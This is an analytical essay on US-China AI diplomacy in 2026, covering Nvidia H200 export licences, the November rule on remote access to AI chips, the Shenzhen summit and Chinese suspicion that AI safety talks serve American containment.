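Bessent said the United States could hold these talks because it was ahead. He doubted that the two sides would be having "the same discussions if they were this far ahead of us", according to the news site Domino Theory. In remarks reported by Reuters, he said the United States would put its own best practices and "U.S. values" into AI models, then "roll those out to the world".

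Three research assistants at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai examined these remarks in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, published on 25 May 2026. They thought Bessent stressed the American lead to show that Washington was raising the subject from strength, and focused on non-state actors to steer the talks away from military rivalry and towards a threat that both governments could acknowledge. In the remark about values they saw "a grander ambition to compete over norms", and they thought the dialogue might serve as a model for regulation elsewhere, such as in the European Union.

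They also questioned the size of the lead. They cited Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbot answers. McGuire puts the gap at eight months. Both measures can be right, since users may hardly notice a difference that matters a great deal for cyberattacks.

The Fudan reading expresses suspicion that Washington wants to write the world's rules for AI. But it calls the resumption of the talks "a positive development" and does not describe them as a distraction from chip controls. Bessent's words support the suspicion fairly well. Keeping models away from terrorists does not require American values, so he evidently hoped the protocol would do more than that.

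### Xi's warning about Taiwan

Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between the two countries. If they handled it badly, he said, they would have "clashes and even conflicts" that put the whole relationship in jeopardy. He said Taiwan independence and peace across the strait were as irreconcilable as fire and water, and told Washington to use "extra caution". Trump did not respond and moved to the next topic, according to an anonymous White House official quoted by the Washington Post (Washington Examiner's *Xi warns Trump of 'clashes' and 'conflicts' over Taiwan*). Taiwan does not appear in the American fact sheet.

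The Chinese readout does not connect Taiwan with TSMC or chips. It also contains no complaint about containment or export controls, although Xi had made one at each of his three meetings with Biden. The closest statement is Xi's wish for "competition within proper limits". Xi may have complained in private. Trump first told reporters that chip controls "didn't come up", then that they "did come up" and that "something could happen on that".

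Xi had a good reason to leave the subject out of the published account. Trade negotiators had reached agreements the day before, and he wanted to present the visit as the start of a stable relationship. But he did not soften his language on Taiwan. The summit therefore fits the pattern of the earlier meetings, in which Xi treated Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty and chips as a separate grievance, though this time he was willing to keep quiet about chips in public.

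### What an H200 licence required

Trump had said in late 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. The bureau had until then presumed that it should refuse licences for such sales, but it would now consider them case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000. That limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which the October 2022 rules first required a licence, on essentially the same scale.

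The conditions were strict:

- The exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay any American customer's order.
- Production for China could not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for users in the United States.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers had received.
- The buyer had to keep the chips from military users and screen anyone who used them remotely.
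- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States had to test a sample from each shipment there.

The US government charges a 25 percent tariff on these chips when they enter the United States on their way to a customer abroad, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. It needed a tariff because American law does not let it charge a fee on exports, Reuters reported. Accounts of the deal usually say that the government takes 25 percent of the revenue. The Fudan analysis attributes this share to the BIS rule, but the tariff is separate from that rule, which contains no such share.

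TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but a chip bound for Shanghai has to go through the United States first, because BIS still presumes that it should refuse a licence if the seller ships the chip from anywhere else.

The condition on foundry capacity also affects Taiwan, because it gives American customers priority over Nvidia's Chinese customers on TSMC's production lines. This is a better example of Washington directing Taiwanese industry to China's disadvantage than most of those the Taiwan Affairs Office has used. The Fudan analysis discusses the licence terms at some length but omits this one.

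The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing does not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in its announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He also pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

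The H200 rule counts against the broad charge of containment, since a government trying to keep advanced computing out of China altogether would not hurry licences through. A government that wanted to stay ahead and also make money might well do so, and the rule therefore confirms the narrower charge that Washington means to keep China behind in AI computing.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

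By the time of the summit, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, for a total of roughly 750,000. Reuters found that Nvidia had not delivered any. Beijing had told Chinese technology companies earlier in the year to pause their orders, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

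American officials said that China was protecting its own chipmakers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April that Beijing wanted to keep its companies' investment focused on domestic industry, and Trump said after the summit that the Chinese "want to develop their own". The Fudan analysis argued that this explanation "risks mistaking effect for cause", because the American terms had made the purchases unattractive. It argued that accepting those terms could make Beijing appear to agree that Washington may take a cut of China's computing infrastructure and set the rules for its supply chain.

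The detour through the United States also raised fears that someone might tamper with the chips or install a back door. The fear is reasonable, because a Chinese buyer can't watch what happens in the testing laboratory. But Reuters' sources described the route mainly as a way around the ban on export fees, and a laboratory doesn't need to alter a chip to check its speed. The detour also adds less to the fear than one might think, because Nvidia, an American company, designs the whole chip. If the US government wanted a back door, the design stage would be a more natural place to add it than the laboratory.

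Beijing's next step helps to separate these motives. In July it told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. They had to say how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported that companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts told Feng that Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of chips for training AI models while domestic chipmakers caught up. For inference, or running finished models, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

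The first deliveries arrived in August. By then, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)).

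This looks like rationing to protect an industry. Beijing let in enough chips to relieve the worst shortage, but not enough to take sales from Huawei. If it had mainly feared back doors, it probably would not have allowed any H200s near ByteDance's or DeepSeek's most valuable models, since ten thousand compromised chips could do great harm. The tariff is also unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because the companies were willing to pay. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

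On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. She did not say why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Suspicion after a partial loosening

Since 2022 Beijing had complained that Washington refused to sell it chips. When Washington offered to sell them, Chinese suspicion shifted to the conditions of the sale and the danger of depending on American chips. One might conclude that nothing Washington does could count against the charge of containment, because withholding chips can be read as holding China back, and selling them as undermining Huawei and keeping China dependent.

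There is some truth in this, but a Chinese official who believes the second half of the argument, that Washington sells chips to hold back Chinese chipmakers, is repeating what American officials have said. Reuters reported that Trump administration officials defended the H200 sales by saying the sales would deter Chinese chip designers from closing the gap with American ones.

The offer was also small and easy to withdraw. It excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In the weeks before the summit, a House committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking tools into line with American ones. After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could "reverse engineer it and leapfrog it". Any company that built its data centres around the H200 would need Washington's permission again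 to buy the next generation of chips. Beijing could find this unacceptable even if it did not believe in an American plot.

Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue when no H200s had arrived and when, according to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, chip controls were "not a major topic" of the summit. So Beijing did not make chips a condition of talking. A few more chip licences are also unlikely to make Beijing trust Washington's proposals on AI risk, since it did not much want the chips already licensed.

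### What Chinese experts wanted from the dialogue

The most suspicious Chinese comments come from unnamed people. Geopolitechs, whose writer has taken part in unofficial exchanges between Chinese and American experts, summarised their doubts before the summit. Many Chinese policy analysts argued that if Washington treated AI as a zero-sum race and kept tightening limits on computing power, China could not fully trust that AI safety proposals were about mutual security "rather than constraining China's technological rise". Some worried that American experts might use joint tests of Chinese models to gather intelligence. Others doubted that any agreement would survive the next change of government in Washington.

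This is close to the cover claim, but it leaves out Taiwan. The analysts' distrust is also conditional, since they tied it to things Washington could stop doing. Some of them said America seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Bessent said the opposite, that America was talking because it was far ahead. Both accounts can't be right about May 2026, and a Chinese analyst who held the first view would probably have taken Bessent's boast as a sign that America was worried.

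The Fudan analysis called chips "the most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Chips are easier to verify than promises about safety because anyone can count deliveries, but it is doubtful that they measure sincerity. An American official could sincerely fear AI-designed pathogens and therefore refuse to sell China the chips that train more capable models. The test applies to China too, and by November the chips were in Hong Kong with American licences but still needed Chinese ones.

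Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the same Fudan centre, was more concerned with who would write the rules. In *Shared safety responsibility*, published in China Daily on 14 May, Cai (2026) called for China and the United States to share responsibility for guardrails. She was willing for the two countries to exchange reports of safety incidents, methods of evaluating models and techniques for detecting deepfakes, provided that both contributed. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks for risk assessment or technology review defined by the United States alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange, according to AI Safety in China.

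Cai accepts much of the charge that the United States is containing China, but she still wants the talks. "Acknowledging competition is not a rejection of cooperation", she wrote in the article, which Fudan University republished. In August the Chinese news site Guancha interviewed her about what it called a campaign to hem in China's high-technology industries. She said the last three American administrations had differed in emphasis but had something in common, according to Fudan University (2026).

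Xiao and her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao proposed narrower cooperation. In May Xiao called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and ways to report AI incidents. One of her concerns was that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. By September she had added a political request that neither government impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This request concerns only the timing of new measures, so it asks much less than an end to the chip controls.

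Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, described Geneva as a "cautious but meaningful step". He wanted to build on the 2024 agreement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, first by bringing in Britain, France and Russia, and then by developing detailed methods for assessing risk. He thought that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and that the two countries would therefore need to agree on red lines for its use.

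In an essay published on the day Trump arrived, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) warned that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective system of governance. Americans who attended the Geneva talks had found the Chinese side much less concerned.

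The Chinese experts who thought most carefully about the AI dialogue discussed the chip controls as an obstacle to it, but none of them brought up Taiwan. The Fudan analysis names SMIC as a Chinese foundry but never mentions Taiwan or says that TSMC makes the H200. Xiao's September article doesn't mention Taiwan either, even where it discusses Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supply chains in which Taiwan takes part. Nor do AI Safety in China's summaries of Cai, Sun and CICIR. These scholars may avoid Taiwan because other specialists handle it, or because including the hardest dispute in the US-China relationship would hurt a proposal for practical cooperation.

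### American arguments for talks with pressure

Chinese suspicion also draws on what Americans publish. McGuire argued before the summit that Trump should agree to talks only if they dealt exclusively with safety, and should combine them with a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Beijing fears falling further behind in AI more than it fears what terrorists might do with it.
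2. As long as it thinks it can catch up, it will not accept limits that slow it down.
3. Tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.
4. Facing much stronger American AI, Beijing would want an agreement that restrained both countries, and would keep it for fear of getting caught.

The third step is plausible, since McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies this year. The fourth is much weaker. The Chinese strategists he cites think arms control weakened the Soviet Union, so they would be least likely to support an agreement when China was weak and under pressure.

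Anthropic made a different case for keeping a lead in a paper it released during the summit. If Chinese models caught up, it argued, companies in both countries would rush to release products and spend less time making them safe. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objected that the paper did not explain how cooperation on safety would survive the tougher controls it recommended. Describing Chinese progress as the result of theft and loopholes, he wrote, would make technical talks "harder, not easier".

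Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, agreed with McGuire that Washington should not trade chips for safety commitments, and he thought a grand bargain was neither realistic nor desirable. McGuire's reason for refusing such a trade is that nobody could verify China's side of it. But Singer wanted the two countries to discuss how to test models for extreme risks, with clear limits on what each would reveal, and did not call for maximum pressure. He noted that Shanghai AI Lab had begun its own evaluations of such risks. His proposal is close enough to Xiao's that either could probably have drafted an agenda the other would accept.

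Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, took the opposite view on the trade. He called the export controls "an act of aggression" and said Washington should consider loosening them in return for a pact on AI safety. Because Americans disagree this openly, it is difficult to treat any one of them as speaking for a settled strategy.

McGuire's plan most resembles the cover claim, since it asks Washington to talk about safety while doing all it can to hold back Chinese AI. But McGuire is open about this. He published the plan under his own name, and he wants Beijing to feel the pressure, so the talks can't disguise it. He also wants the controls to lead eventually to an agreement, rather than using the talks to serve the controls. His article does not mention Taiwan.

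Bessent's remarks deserve more weight because he was in office and the White House expected him to lead the talks. He too said openly that America intended to stay ahead. The American statements therefore show that Washington meant to compete and talk at the same time, but not that the talks were a pretence.

They do give Beijing grounds for the other fear, that the talks are a trap. According to Domino Theory, McGuire told Politico that a larger lead would let the United States develop the AI rules it thought best and then push China to adopt them. This is almost exactly the arrangement Cai said China would refuse. A Chinese negotiator could believe Washington was sincerely worried about AI and still expect it to offer an agreement that kept China behind the United States.

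The Trump administration went against McGuire's advice in May 2026 by combining the talks with licences for the H200. McGuire complained to Reuters that any such deal meant "a smaller U.S. lead in AI over China".

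## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips and the Shenzhen summit

Xi and Trump had agreed in May to an AI dialogue, but it still had no date when Xi began a state visit to Washington on 23 September 2026. By the time he left, a month had been set for its next session, and the dialogue was going by two different names. On 16 November, three days before the presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen, the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting the best American AI chips in other countries.

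### Two versions of the Washington agreement

US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's visit. These were probably their first official talks on the subject since Geneva. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the meetings to work on a channel for AI emergencies, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

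Chinese commentators had been suspicious of AI talks since the summer. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. They also correctly predicted that Washington would tighten its chip controls further, but they did not tell Beijing to stay away from the talks.

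The White House announced the results late on 25 September, and China published its list the next day. The two texts match almost word for word on AI. The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for reporting SI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents.

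The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Beijing may have agreed only that the Americans could use whatever term they liked. Even so, the mismatch is a reason for caution about agreements that only Washington reports.

The word "risks" in the Chinese text is more important. China left it out when describing the planned talks after Woodside in 2023 and again in May 2026. Its inclusion in September suggests that American negotiators got Beijing to accept risk as part of the dialogue's official purpose, though the word "benefits" still allows discussion of chips.

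The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would share. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

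China's list of eight items includes neither Taiwan nor chip controls. The list covers only what the two sides agreed on, so Xi may well have raised both subjects. Still, Beijing announced an AI dialogue without attaching either grievance to it. On 28 September it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

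Trump seemed less interested in AI risk than Xi. He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report.

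This offer was more balanced than his talk in May of spreading American values through AI. An exchange of testing methods is also close to what Chinese scholars such as Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong had asked for.

But Bessent warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and said their interests would not always coincide. On trade, he said Washington wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple". According to Reuters, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

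The Reuters report contains no hint of a new chip rule. Bessent's Treasury Department was presumably already working on one, because the Commerce Department issued the rule six days later and credited the Treasury with helping to write it.

### What the rule requires

Until then, export controls had dealt mainly with where chips went. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The company's engineers stayed in China and trained their models over the internet.

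The new rule has four main parts, according to the official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026):

- **Data centres.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that remotely supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
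- **Five countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
- **Foundries.** Chipmakers and packaging companies get fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip.
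- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** BIS formally cancels this worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, which it had never enforced.

A "large amount" of computing power means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS rates single chips with the same kind of score, and the most powerful chip it will consider licensing for China case by case scores just under 21,000. A data centre therefore reaches the limit when it rents roughly 570 such chips to Chinese companies, or fewer if the chips are newer. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among sites that work as a linked whole.

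That is a low limit for companies that train large models. Washington had been willing to license some Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, more than a hundred times as many chips. The two policies make sense together only if the rule mainly targets the newer chips that Washington will not sell to China. Chinese companies could use those chips by renting them abroad, which also let them avoid Beijing's limits on importing the H200.

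The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". Companies can send comments to BIS until 19 January.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a narrow reason for the rule in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. That is a fair description of the loophole, since it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip to a company that can use the same chip remotely.

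The rule's own summary is more explicit: the aim is to "undermine the ability" of companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. This aim is not limited to companies that work with the Chinese army. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for frontier AI, for "military and civilian purposes". Beijing could quote either document to support its charge that the US is trying to contain China.

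The charge again fits AI better than it fits the whole economy. The data-centre licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A government trying to hold back Chinese business in general would be unlikely to exempt a technology that companies like Alibaba and ByteDance depend on.

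### The Treasury's part, and the timing

According to BIS's press release, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Bessent, who ran the Treasury, was also the main American voice on the AI dialogue. In the same month that he offered to exchange methods for testing advanced AI, his department helped write a rule that would make it harder for Chinese companies to train it. For anyone in Beijing who already distrusted the dialogue, this is probably the most useful fact in the episode.

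The offer may still have been sincere, since a minister can want Chinese models to be both weaker and safer. Agencies also rarely announce that somebody else wrote their rules, so the line may reflect a quarrel in Washington more than policy towards China.

Washington had strong domestic reasons to act in November. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's best-known critic of chip controls, had just resigned. The New York Times had reported that he had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing called the spying accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that company secrets or national security had been compromised.

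Dille (2026), in *Commerce department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Morrison Foerster mentioned predictions that Congress would closely examine the administration's handling of chip smuggling. The scandal explains the rule's date better than its contents, because officials are unlikely to have drafted such a complicated rule in a week or two, and lawyers had expected parts of it. But if officials were hurrying to answer critics at home, they may have given little thought to how the rule would look at the Shenzhen summit.

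A week before it announced the rule on remote access, Washington kept another control suspended, probably as part of its trade truce with China. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, and then suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day the truce also expires.

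### What the two ministries said

The Foreign and Commerce Ministries both responded on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", in Xinhua's words, and said they ran counter to the "common understandings reached by the two sides". He promised "necessary measures" to protect China's rights and interests.

According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the US restrictions "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state". The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures to safeguard its "sovereignty, security and development interests" if Washington were to "insist on going its own way", and asked Washington to return to resolving differences "through consultation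 and cooperation".

The published agreements do not make clear which understanding Beijing says Washington broke. None of the eight items in China's September list is a promise to freeze chip controls. The closest are a general commitment to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and the extension of earlier trade agreements. Xi and Trump may have reached a private understanding, or the ministries may have meant only that new restrictions went against the spirit of the summits. Either way, the accusation lets Beijing blame Washington for departing from the presidents' agreement without attacking Trump himself.

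As reported, neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue. The Commerce Ministry had raised it in its October protest about Chinese AI products and had more reason to do so in November, because the new rule limits the training of the models the dialogue is about. The ministry could have asked how Washington expected to discuss advanced AI with companies it was trying to stop from building such systems. It may have stayed silent to protect the dialogue from the dispute, or it may simply have kept to trade.

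Neither ministry mentioned Taiwan, although the rule's section on foundries gave them an opportunity to, since much of the extra checking will fall on TSMC. The Commerce Ministry's threat did refer to "sovereignty", but that is a stock term and probably has nothing to do with the island. The Taiwan Affairs Office had combined the subjects of Taiwan and chip controls on 4 November, when it complained about Taipei's own plans for controls. But the ministries that deal with Washington kept them separate when the control was American and the presidents were about to meet.

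### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump arrived on 18 November for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and Xi greeted him at the airport. Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They met for an hour the next day. Xi spoke of managing differences and said Trump's efforts would "go down in history". Trump said that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

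In his opening remarks, Trump talked about Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the trade balance and American farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with farm trade, because progress was easier there than on AI or chip controls.

The two governments did discuss AI, but they gave different accounts of what they had agreed:

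| Subject | Who reported it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI | Trump | The leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed |
| AI in general | China's account | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
| Military decisions | Bessent | The leaders agreed that humans must always be involved when AI is used |
| Taiwan | China's account | Xi urged Trump to do the right thing, and Trump said that the US does not support Taiwan independence |

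Trump gave no details of the guardrails, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent's claim is the most important of the four. In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi had promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas Bessent described a promise covering all military decisions. But no written statement after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America.

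China's phrase about human control does not confirm what Bessent said, because it states a general principle that people should control AI and makes no specific military commitment. Xi had used similar words in Washington in September. The sentence agreed in Lima was narrower, but both governments published it. Until Beijing repeats the military promise in writing, it is safer to treat it as Bessent's understanding of a conversation.

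Trump told Xi that the United States "does not support" independence for Taiwan, according to a Xinhua account reported in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). Hours earlier, Taiwan's government had said that the island was not the focus of the talks. The United States has long used this wording, so Trump conceded little even in the Chinese version. Beijing would have liked him to say that he opposes independence.

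It is unclear whether the two governments held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, as they had promised, or counted the presidents' conversation as the next exchange. It is also unclear whether China has carried out its threat of countermeasures. The Commerce Ministry had threatened them if Washington persisted, and in a literal sense Washington did so two days later, when the rule took effect.

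### How hard a test this was

This episode tested Beijing's willingness to keep talking more directly than any other since 2022. In September Xiao had asked both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a meeting. Washington then imposed a rule about training advanced AI just before the Shenzhen summit, and its press release linked the Treasury to the rule. Beijing protested for a day and then gave Trump an unusually warm welcome.

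This makes it very hard to argue that Beijing sees a new chip control as reason enough to break off high-level contact. It also suggests that Beijing had not made a halt to new controls a firm condition for discussing AI, since AI came up in Shenzhen anyway. Beijing evidently does not treat a chip rule, even a badly timed one, the way it treats American arms sales to Taiwan, which it cited when it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024.

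But the test was easier to pass than it looks. Xi was hosting APEC and wanted to show that China could keep relations with Washington steady while it received the region's leaders. Canceling his meeting with Trump in protest at the rule would have spoiled his own event and put the trade truce at risk, and the rule had not yet deprived any Chinese company of computing power. He could have gone ahead with the meeting even if he thought the AI talks were worthless.

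The AI dialogue itself would be a better place to look for the effects of suspicion, because Beijing can weaken it without giving up much. It could send diplomats without technical knowledge, as Americans say it did in Geneva, or agree to sessions and contribute nothing. Some parts of the agenda also need more trust than others. Governments that distrust each other can still use an incident channel, and may need it more than friendly governments would. Comparing methods for testing models is harder, because some Chinese analysts already fear that the Americans would use joint tests to gather intelligence. If Beijing accepts the channel but delays the exchange on testing, suspicion would be a natural explanation.

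Trump and Xi agreed to little of substance on AI in Shenzhen, and Trump may be as responsible for that as Xi. Two months earlier, Trump had said he did not want guardrails to endanger the American lead, and his officials have not explained which "joint guardrails" he had in mind. An empty dialogue could result from Chinese distrust, American reluctance or both, and the public statements do not show which.

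Beijing also has reasons to wait before retaliating. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule expire on 10 January, and companies can ask for changes to the remote-access rule until 19 January. Chinese companies will not feel the full effect of the remote-access rule until the licence deadline for data centres abroad on 17 February. By then, the data centres must have a licence, cut back what they rent to China or risk losing access to American chips.

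## Whether the framing leads Beijing to see AI talks as cover

No Chinese official appears to have said publicly that American offers of AI risk talks are cover for a strategy on Taiwan. Chinese newspapers and commentators have come much closer to saying that the offers are cover for a strategy on technology, mostly between July and September 2026, when Washington was restricting Chinese AI while preparing to discuss AI with Beijing.

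Chinese leaders' private views are harder to establish. Officials may accuse Washington of containment and of hollowing out Taiwan because they believe it, want chips, hope to sway Taiwanese voters, or are repeating their office's standard line. Only believing the accusations would give them much reason to distrust the AI dialogue.

### The nearest statements

Hu Dingkun (2026) wrote in *Who Is the "Supervillain" of Global AI?* that American politicians were demonising Chinese AI to make further containment look legitimate. The article appeared in July in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper. Hu also accused Washington of invoking "safety" to preserve its lead, but that complaint was about restrictions on American models. In June the Commerce Department had temporarily barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to partners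 the government approved. Hu ended by asking the two countries to manage AI's risks together, which suggests Hu did not see all American talk of risk as a pretext.

CCTV News' *America Builds an AI Wall* (2026), an August commentary, likewise called "security" an excuse for monopoly, though it was about blacklists and import bans, not talks. The Chinese word in both articles is 安全, which means "safety" as well as "security". Chinese readers have heard for years that Washington abuses this word to justify chip controls, and the same word appears in any proposal to discuss AI safety. They can therefore come to suspect the talks too, even if no one argues that they should.

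The closest thing to an explicit accusation of cover came in September and was aimed at a company. On 10 September Global Times relayed a warning from three Anthropic researchers that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to the translation in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He said this would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that Washington should keep restricting chips and chipmaking tools.

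Global Times replied that the essay only appeared to be about global AI security and was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The same day, Beijing Daily republished a commentary, *Taking Aim at China's AI!* (2026), which said the proposal had torn the disguise off some people in American technology circles.

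The paper had been willing to report the extinction warning. The obvious difference three days later was that the warning came with chip controls. The paper's description of the essay was partly fair, since Amodei did want to slow AI down and keep China behind, but he said both openly, so "disguise" is the wrong word.

The Foreign Ministry was more careful. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and called on all parties to develop AI openly. Less than two weeks later, in Washington, Xi agreed to a date for the next AI exchange.

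Some Europeans had a similar worry. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the British institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) urged people to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but "not as cover for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing". People outside the Chinese government who believe the risks are real can also see how someone might misuse them.

The most senior Chinese official to touch on this subject was Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In an essay published on 13 September, he warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to impose technology controls, monopolise standards and build closed systems, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Head of Chinese Intelligence Warns of AI Risks* (2026). A proposal for common safety tests could easily look like an attempt to monopolise standards. But Chen was accusing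 Washington of using security to justify controls, not of using talks to hide them.

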